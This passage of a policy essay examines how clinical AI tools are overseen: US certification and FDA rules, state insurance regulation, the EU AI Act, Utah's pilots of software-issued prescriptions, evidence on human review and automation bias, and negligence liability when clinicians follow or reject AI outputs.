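ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Developers may still provide the information, but hospitals that want to be sure of getting it will have to require it in their contracts, as Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises.

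When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Its other main reason was that developers reported most clinical users did not engage with the information. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save more than $1.5 billion in regulatory costs.

TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that removing it would shift the burden of vetting AI onto them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

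Low use by clinicians is a weak reason to remove information about a developer's validation data. A nurse answering an alert has no time and little reason to read it. The committee that decides whether to buy the tool needs to read it only once, and its decision affects every patient. A large health system can negotiate for the same details, but a hospital with 50 beds may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

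### Which tools the FDA regulates

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
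3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The exemption depends heavily on human review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what data the software uses, how they developed and validated it, and what is missing from the patient's record. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion even if the developer explains it well, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the law.

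Under this interpretation, many hospital alerts are still regulated devices. The FDA's examples include software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician, and software that analyzes hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs of deterioration. The agency counts repeated readings as a pattern, so the second example fails the first criterion as well as the fourth.

#### What changed in January 2026

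The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid regulation. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets the criteria.

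The FDA may now also decline to enforce its device rules against some risk scores, such as a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same tool remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Likewise, the FDA will not enforce the rules against a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant, but it will regulate one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in the hospital and guide an immediate response. The FDA would probably treat a score that prompts a conversation about end-of-life care like the transplant tool, provided the score's data and methods are well accepted.

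Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it added conditions Congress never wrote and held back useful software. The change on single recommendations seems sensible in simple cases. If a patient should clearly receive one antibiotic, adding a worse one to the list does not make the software safer.

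However, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The developer will have to decide when a case has only one right answer, and the software may be wrong about that. The FDA also made the changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size.

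The law firm Cooley criticizes the FDA from the other side. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single paper from 2004. That 2004 paper is a weak basis for a policy, but the recent experiments with clinicians provide much better evidence that people follow wrong outputs, even when they have time to read the case. Those experiments do not establish the FDA's further claim that urgency makes automation bias worse.

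The exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will not rely on it too much, but in those experiments explanations did little to help clinicians reject wrong outputs. If that is generally true, a clear explanation is a poor reason to exempt a tool from outside testing. The best argument for the exemption is practical. Palmieri and colleagues note that the FDA would need a much larger budget to examine all health care AI, and that companies would have to invest heavily to meet its demands.

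The exemption has the useful side effect of giving developers who want to stay outside device regulation a reason to describe their data and validation, which is much of what ONC will no longer require. But this will not help with every tool, since none of the FDA's examples is a tool that forecasts how many days of care an insurer will cover.

### Insurers and state regulators

Insurers mainly answer to state insurance departments. In 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI. By early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it, according to KFF.

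The bulletin covers all types of insurance and every stage of the business, from pricing to claims. It reminds insurers that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing law, including the bans on unfair trade practices and illegal discrimination. Insurers should have written policies on how they use AI, and controls to reduce the risk of harm. Regulators may ask how an insurer or its vendor developed a model, how it is used and what results it produces. They may also request records of validation, testing and audits.

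Some states have written similar powers into statute. In Texas, the insurance commissioner may at any time audit and inspect an automated system used in utilization review. California requires insurers to assess their tools periodically and revise them to make them as accurate and reliable as possible. Such audits and assessments could reveal faults that can't be seen in any single file, such as forecasts that are consistently too short for patients who live alone. But an audit power protects patients only if the department uses it and employs people who can interpret the results.

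An auditor would also need to choose the right measure of accuracy. If an insurer stops paying around the date a model predicts, many patients will leave then, and the forecast will appear correct. The auditor would learn more from what happened to patients afterward, including falls, returns to the hospital and successful appeals.

State regulators have little power over Medicare Advantage and self-funded employer plans, so oversight of the tool in those plans depends largely on federal agencies and on the insurer itself.

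### European duties on makers and users

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight between the company that provides an AI system and the organization that uses it, which the law calls the deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. They also include AI for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage and pricing health insurance.

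Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations.

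Awareness alone may not achieve much, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's first trial. A provider could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with an on-screen warning, but it would do more for patients by testing whether users catch its system's errors.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A hospital would have difficulty meeting this standard if it gave the task to a nurse who could not challenge the output or had no time to do so. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The Joint Commission recommends similar monitoring in the United States but does not require it.

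The Act's duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, for the listed uses and on August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest. Under either timetable, the duties do not yet apply to a European hospital whose sepsis or deterioration tool is high-risk because it is a medical device.

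## When software acts before a person has looked

Hospitals and insurers usually have a person check a tool's output before it takes effect. But if oversight shows that a tool is very accurate, an institution may prefer to let its outputs take effect first and have people check them later, or check only some of them.

| Timing of review | What happens to a wrong output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | A reviewer can stop it before it affects the patient | An insurer's denials on medical necessity |
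| Review afterwards | It takes effect, and a reviewer can reverse it later | A physician reads the week's prescriptions on Friday |
| Review of a sample | It takes effect, and a reviewer will probably never see it | A physician reads one prescription in ten |
| No case review | It takes effect, and only tool oversight or a complaint can reveal it | An insurer's automatic approvals |

Review after the software has acted protects a patient only if it happens before the harm develops. A physician who reviews a prescription for acne cream a week late can still tell the patient to stop using it, but a week could be too long for a blood thinner. Reviewing a sample of prescriptions does little for a patient whose prescription was wrong, but it lets the institution estimate how often the software makes mistakes.

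### Where software already acts first

Insurers' automatic approvals are the most familiar case. A clinician has already seen the patient and requested the service, and the software decides only whether the insurer will pay, so these approvals are less drastic than they sound.

Some eye-screening devices make a diagnosis without a clinician. A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether the patient has diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. The FDA authorized the first such device, IDx-DR, in 2018. In the trial supporting the authorization, the device detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. Patients with a positive result see an eye specialist, who can recognize a false alarm. Those with a negative result go home, so the 13% whose disease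 the device misses may not find out until their next screening.

Medicare may soon pay for more software of this kind. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that in July CMS proposed a new payment track for 21 software services, including retinal screening. The law firm warns that each extra use of autonomous software costs very little, so a fee for each use could raise spending without clearly improving patients' health.

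### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets software prescribe under agreements not to enforce particular state rules against a company. The state's AI office and its licensing division can make these agreements for up to 12 months and extend them twice, by a year each time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Every prescription still carries a licensed physician's name. Federal law still applies, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

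#### Renewals by Doctronic

The first company, Doctronic, began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Its software covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. The patient photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks the prescription against a national database of dispensed drugs, then asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

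Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians approve every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients and review every renewal for the next 1,000 after it is issued. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first stage, so that each group of medications needs advance approval until the software has handled 250 prescriptions in that group. This is sensible, since 250 renewals of common blood pressure pills would not show how the software handles a rarely used drug.

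In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They warned in a letter that patients who keep refilling a drug without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*. The state refused, and the main reason it gave in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) was that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This answered the board's concern about the pilot's current stage but not its objection to later stages.

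In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which went to a second physician. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The physicians considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

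Out of 1,000 requests, the software would therefore recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and the second would share those doubts in about 22 cases. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

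#### First prescriptions by Nolla Health

The pilot with Nolla Health, which began on October 5, 2026, goes further because no physician has previously prescribed the drug. An adult with acne uploads photographs of their face and answers questions about their health. The software scores the severity of the acne and chooses among eight medicines that patients apply to the skin. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the size of each stage:

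1. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The state requires two physicians to do so independently.
2. For the next 400 patients, the software issues the prescriptions and a physician reviews all of them weekly.
3. After 500 patients, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

Nolla needs the state's approval to move to the next stage. Its software's decisions must match the physicians' at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks a prescription or sends the patient to a physician, for example because of pregnancy. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having every prescription approved in advance. The medical licensing board chooses a physician to oversee the reviews.

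No results from the pilot's patients are public yet. Nolla's chief medical advisor told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the software agreed with doctors in over 96% of the company's internal tests.

### The case for dropping advance approval

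Requiring a reviewer's approval before software acts is worthwhile only if the reviewer improves on the software, which becomes harder as the software gets better. Several studies suggest that reviewers may no longer improve on the software in some diagnostic tasks.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. They averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it after giving their own. The AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the AI alone and the clinicians working with it was not statistically significant, so the trial does not prove that the clinicians made the software's answers worse, but it also gives no sign that they improved them.

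*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, covering many tasks besides medicine. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

*Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis*, a 2026 meta-analysis, compares AI with clinicians on the same patients in eight studies. AI had a sensitivity and specificity of 88%, while clinicians had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 80%. At these rates, among 100 patients with cancer and 100 with pancreatitis, AI would make 24 mistakes and clinicians would make 43. But the studies differed a lot in their methods and lacked a formal paired test of the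 difference between AI and clinicians.

Many trials don't compare physicians using the software with the software alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. This is a good reason to give physicians the software, but it doesn't show whether they did better with it than the software would have done alone.

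The strongest evidence from real patients comes from breast cancer screening. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomized more than 100,000 women to this usual system or to one in which software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two. Hernström and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Digital Health, report that the software-guided system required 44% fewer readings and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial supports removing a second reader when the risk is low but provides little evidence about removing the only reader.

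#### Delay and scarce staff

Advance approval also takes time. If a physician spent three minutes reviewing each of the 720 renewals in the Doctronic example, the physician would work for 36 hours and hold back about 22 renewals that two physicians doubted. That is more than an hour and a half of review for each renewal held back, and many of the 22 might have done no harm.

Waiting can hurt patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The potential gain from automatic renewal is much smaller. Doctronic's co-founder attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes patients who cannot afford the drug.

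The memorandum's better argument is that ordinary renewals already get little scrutiny. Clinicians often approve them from a queue without looking closely at recent test results, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. If these are the real alternatives to the software, comparing it with a physician who studies the whole chart is unfair. However, the state office admits that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that up-to-date records matter most for chronic illness, which is what Doctronic's software handles.

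### Results that may not carry over

Software that outperforms clinicians on selected cases may do worse on the patients who use it. Every patient in the pancreas comparison had either cancer or pancreatitis, while a patient with abdominal pain could have dozens of other conditions. The clinicians in Everett's study worked from written cases, in which someone had already collected the relevant facts. An app has to collect them itself, from a patient who may forget to mention a medicine or take a blurred photograph. The Utah office acknowledges that nobody knows how the people who choose automatic renewal differ from other patients.

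Staged review is a reasonable reply to this objection, because it tests the software on its real users while a physician can still intervene. It works much less well for rare harms. If the software seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients will be seriously harmed. Sampling does not solve the problem, because if the software later issues 5,000 prescriptions a month and five are dangerous, a 10% random sample would miss all five 59% of the time.

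Advance approval would not reveal a rare harm much sooner, but it would give someone a chance to prevent it. The best substitute is to collect reports of harm from patients and pharmacists instead of waiting for harm to appear in the sample. Utah requires immediate review of every reported adverse event, and pharmacists can see that a prescription came from software and refer it to a physician. Reporting works best for quick, obvious harms, because a patient whose blood pressure drug has slowly stopped working may have nothing to report.

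### Skills and patients' wishes

Clinicians may lose skills they stop using. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centers that had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

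The Polish doctors' results got worse while they were working alongside the software, which weakens this argument for advance approval. Reviewing the software's outputs all day may preserve skill no better than letting it work alone. Clinicians probably need regular cases that they handle without AI. They would need this practice even more if software took over the easy cases, because they would be left with the difficult ones. Nolla's chief medical advisor argues that dermatologists should spend their time on melanoma instead of basic acne, but seeing basic acne also helps young dermatologists learn to recognize unusual cases.

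Some patients will want a person to decide. Utah's pilots let patients ask for a physician at any time, and Nolla's patients can have a free consultation. These options respect patients' wishes if the physician is available and knows enough about the case. John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools should not practice medicine on their own, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's medical board to press for continued physician oversight.

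Nolla charges about $5 a month for the app, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. For some of them, the alternative to the software may be no treatment. That possibility strengthens the case for the pilots, but it also makes patients' acceptance of the software weak evidence that they prefer it.

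### Are wrongful approvals harmless?

Wrongly approving care can harm patients. An unnecessary operation carries the usual risks of surgery, and an unnecessary scan can reveal a harmless abnormality that leads to a biopsy. Laws that let software approve care but not deny it rest on the idea that a wrongful approval costs only money, which is often but not always true. The requesting doctor is supposed to prevent unnecessary care, and an insurer's review is a second check at best. Even so, an insurer could have clinicians read a random sample of automatic approvals for risky procedures, which would cost little and would not delay care.

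Wrongful approvals are more dangerous in prescribing because the patient then receives the drug. Utah's AI office proposed extra precautions for several drugs on Doctronic's list. Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the software would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and a yes to any of these would send the patient to a physician. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. The state removed flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list.

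The safer mistake therefore depends on the decision. In uncertain cases, an insurer's software should lean towards approval, while prescribing software should lean towards refusal, provided the patient is promptly referred to a physician. The state office took this view of Doctronic's unnecessary referrals, calling such overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

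### Evidence for moving to the next stage

Utah's requirement of 95% agreement is clear and easy to check, but physicians could meet it by following the software. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84% of the time. Because they had access to the list, the figure does not show how often they would have chosen a diagnosis on it without seeing it. Utah's test would be much more informative if Nolla's physicians chose a treatment before seeing the software's choice.

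The result also depends on how the company counts agreement between the software and physicians. Doctronic's software would fail a 95% threshold if only the first physician's opinion counted (91%), but pass if a second physician could overrule the first (97%). A regulator should choose the counting method before seeing the results. It should also weight disagreements by the harm they could cause, since a disagreement over two similar creams matters far less than one over a prescription for a pregnant patient. Doctronic already rates its disagreements by medical risk.

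The requirement of no missed hard stops is less strict than it sounds, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test it. If 10 of Nolla's first 100 patients should trigger one and the software catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in four (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Nolla could get a far better estimate, without putting anyone at risk, by running several hundred invented patients with known hard stops through the software. Utah plans for outside auditors to stress-test these safeguards.

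A stage should also apply only to the version of the software whose results justified it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its initial approval and faces less scrutiny the second time. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious referrals. Physicians thought about 87 referrals per 1,000 requests were unnecessary and about 193 were right. A more permissive version would send some of the 87 straight to the pharmacy, but it might do the same with some of the 193. The existing results come from the more cautious version, so the kinds of request affected by the change should go back to advance approval.

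## Who answers for harm, and by what standard of care

The fifth premise of the argument for human review is that someone answers for the harm when the check fails. Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries a licensed physician's name, so a patient knows whom to blame, but a court might not agree. In the United States and Europe, a claim against a clinician usually depends on the law of negligence. The patient must prove four elements:

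1. Duty: the clinician owed the patient reasonable care.
2. Breach: the clinician fell short of the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonable professional in the same circumstances.
3. Causation: the breach caused the injury.
4. Damage: the patient suffered an injury for which the law awards compensation.

A wrong prediction does not by itself prove any of these elements. Courts judge the clinician's conduct, and a reasonable decision can still harm the patient.

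### Following and rejecting an output

An output can be right or wrong, and a physician can follow or reject it. The table applies the four elements to a sepsis tool.

| Physician's decision | Example | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a right output | Treats a flagged patient who has sepsis | No claim, because the decision did no damage |
| Follows a wrong output | Sends home an unflagged patient who has sepsis | Liable if a reasonable physician would have recognized the illness without an alert, and earlier treatment would probably have prevented the injury |
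| Rejects a right output | Dismisses the alert for a patient who has sepsis | Liable if the dismissal was unreasonable and earlier treatment would probably have prevented the injury |
| Rejects a wrong output | Withholds antibiotics from a flagged patient who does not need them | No claim, because the decision did no damage |

A physician who follows a wrong output cannot simply blame the tool. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026), which mainly analyzes English law, considers a clinician who stops investigating after a tool fails to flag a brain tumor. Relying on the tool would ordinarily be reasonable if it had been recommended by NICE, which issues national clinical guidance in England. Relying on it could be negligent if other test results contradicted the output, or if nobody had validated the tool for that kind of patient. A physician can also cause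 injury by acting on a false alarm, for example by ordering rapid fluids for a dialysis patient.

When a physician rejects a correct output, the court has to consider what the physician knew at the time. In the earlier worked example, 950 of the 1,350 alerts were false. A physician who examines a flagged patient, finds nothing and dismisses the alert has probably acted reasonably, even if the patient turns out to have sepsis. Dismissing the alert without examining the patient is much harder to defend, because an examination takes minutes and untreated sepsis can kill.

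Even a clear breach may not lead to compensation, because causation is hard to prove. Suppose 20% of sepsis patients die with prompt treatment and 30% die with late treatment. Out of every 30 patients who die after late treatment, 20 would have died anyway, so a family can show only a one-in-three chance that the delay caused the death. The usual test requires more than one in two. On statistics alone, a delay must therefore more than double the risk of death before a family can win. A hospital that ignores alerts could cause many deaths over the years and owe no compensation for any of them, except in some American states, which compensate patients for the lost chance of survival.

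Missing records can help a patient's legal claim. Berz notes that English courts may draw conclusions against a defendant who had a duty to keep evidence and failed to. A hospital that deletes its tool's outputs, or keeps only a few words about why a physician dismissed an alert, could find it harder to defend a careful decision.

Human review is meant to catch wrong outputs, but when a physician rejects one, no lawsuit follows and often nobody records it. Physicians who wanted only to avoid lawsuits would act on nearly every alert, since an unnecessary blood test rarely leads to a claim.

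### When a tool becomes part of ordinary practice

The standard of care traditionally depends on custom, meaning what other physicians normally do. Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the practice must have a logical basis. Some US states have moved from custom to asking what a reasonable physician would do, though jurors' ideas of what is reasonable probably still depend on what is common.

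While few physicians use a tool, ignoring it follows custom and is therefore fairly safe legally. Once most use it, a physician who does not will have to explain why, and one who follows it can point to common practice. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, expects this change to happen gradually, and faster in some specialties than others, according to Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026).

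However, custom is a poor guide to whether a tool works. Many hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model, which missed 67% of sepsis cases in the Michigan study. A physician there who was reassured by the absence of an alert might have been following common practice. Under *Bolitho*, an English court could reject such a practice as illogical, and a published validation study would be good evidence for the patient.

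### Better average accuracy and the duty to defer

Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in a 2019 article, which Berz cites, that in some areas of diagnosis malpractice law would eventually require physicians to use technology that outperforms them. There is precedent in *Marriott v West Midlands HA* (1999), where an English court was prepared to find it illogical not to refer a patient for further investigation, even though the chance of serious harm was small. A physician who ignores a proven tool available at little cost and misses a disease is in a similar position.

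Berz replies that better average accuracy does not by itself create a duty to defer. Negligence law concerns the individual patient, and a tool that is better on average may be worse for that patient. Suppose a tool is right for 900 of 1,000 patients and a physician is right for 800. But for 100 of those patients, who belong to a group that barely appeared in the training data, the tool is right for only 60 and the physician for 80. Always deferring to the tool would mean 100 fewer errors overall but 20 more in that group. The best policy is to follow the physician for that group and the tool for everyone else, which gives the right answer for 920 patients.

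The example supports Berz's objection to automatic deference, but a physician who ignored the tool would make 120 more errors than one who used it selectively. The example also assumes that the physician knows which group the tool performs poorly for. Without that information, deferring to the tool might still be more reasonable.

Berz also argues that a tool may outperform the average doctor but not the particular doctor being sued. This argument is less persuasive, because the legal standard is that of an ordinary skilled professional and is not lowered for a weaker doctor. An unusually good diagnostician might make the argument, but would need some evidence of outperforming the tool.

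Berz would recognize a duty to follow a tool only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the clinician can understand in clinical terms why it produced its output. Clinicians would then need a reason to depart from the output, such as a patient outside the tool's intended use. Approval and endorsement are sensible conditions, but requiring an explanation may protect patients less than Berz hopes, because in experiments explanations did little to help clinicians reject wrong outputs.

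A ward alert like the one in the worked example is wrong about seven times in ten, so it would be unreasonable to require clinicians to treat every patient it flags. A duty to check on each of those patients is more plausible.

### What mock jurors decide

There are too few real negligence cases about medical AI to study how this works in practice, so Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) used a simulated case in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

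*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment that was later repeated. In both experiments, participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI tool to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The tool recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, which in the first experiment was five times the standard dose. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

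Tobia and colleagues recruited 2,000 American adults in 2020. A repeat of their study analyzed data from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

| Dose the physician gave | Tool's advice | U.S. adults, 2020 | U.S. adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
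|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 experiment, physicians were rated 1.22 points higher when the dose they gave matched the tool's advice, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised their rating by only 0.68 points. These ratings do not support legal scholars' earlier warning that a physician who accepted unusual advice from a tool would face more liability than one who rejected it and gave standard care.

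Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became more common. But it seems to have shrunk among American adults, with the tool's agreement adding only 0.42 points in 2023. The two samples came from different survey companies, so this may not be a real change in opinion.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that, for a missed brain bleed, participants sided with the patient 56.3% of the time when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. The difference between 56.3% and 50% was not statistically significant,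 so agreeing with an AI that was wrong gave the radiologist little protection. Rejecting a correct AI finding considerably weakened the radiologist's case.

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them less likely to side with the patient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 34% of those told that 1% of the AI's negative results were wrong.

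That statistic can mislead. The sepsis tool in the worked example misses 20% of patients with sepsis, but because sepsis is uncommon, only 100 of its 8,650 negative results (1.2%) are wrong. A jury would probably be more forgiving of a physician who relied on the tool if it heard the 1.2% figure instead of the 20% figure.

Blame also depends on whether the clinician reviews the case before seeing the AI's output. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors in which an AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly rejected the finding. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. A hospital that asks reviewers to judge the case first may therefore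 protect them legally as well as measure their independence.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face worry and unnecessary tests. But the participants read short descriptions and did not hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. None of the cases involved a ward alert that is usually false.

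### What professional bodies expect

Unlike a lawsuit, discipline by a licensing board does not require that a patient was harmed. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards says a physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI. Physicians should be able to give a reason for following a recommendation and should document their reason for departing from one. Following a recommendation without a reason may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome". A physician who follows a correct output without a reason could therefore face discipline, although not a lawsuit.

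If the tool is a black box, the physician should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output. Duke's emergency physicians would have had trouble doing this, because the nurses who called them did not know why the model had flagged a patient.

The Federation of State Medical Boards only advises the state boards, which license physicians and can discipline them. Some boards have adopted policies of their own. Under the New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025), sanctions range from a letter of concern to loss of the license. In May 2026, the federation formed a group to draft guidance for the boards, especially on tools that work with little or no physician supervision (Federation of State Medical Boards, 2026).

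The American Medical Association's (AMA) policies are lobbying positions and do not bind physicians or courts either. They place less of the burden on physicians than the federation does. The policies reprinted in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) oppose penalizing physicians for not using AI while standards remain unsettled, and oppose holding them liable for a tool's performance when they had no reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety. Policies adopted in June 2026 oppose replacing physician review with AI in coverage decisions, according to the association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*.

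Nurses' organizations take a position closer to the federation's. A 2026 report from the American Nurses Association describes nurses as the final accountable decision-makers and names automation bias as a main risk to patients, according to HIT Consultant (2026). The report is advisory, and state law and nursing boards set the binding rules. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *HB4804* would amend the state's nursing law to require that AI decision support be under a registered nurse's control. That requirement would be hard to reconcile with a workflow like Duke's, in which the nurse saw the score but could not order treatment.

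In Britain, the General Medical Council can remove a doctor from the register, so its guidance has more force than the AMA's. Berz cites the council's general rules on consent and records, which require doctors to help patients make informed choices and to explain uncertainty. If a doctor knows that a tool performs worse for people like the patient, English law may require the doctor to tell the patient.

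### Hospitals

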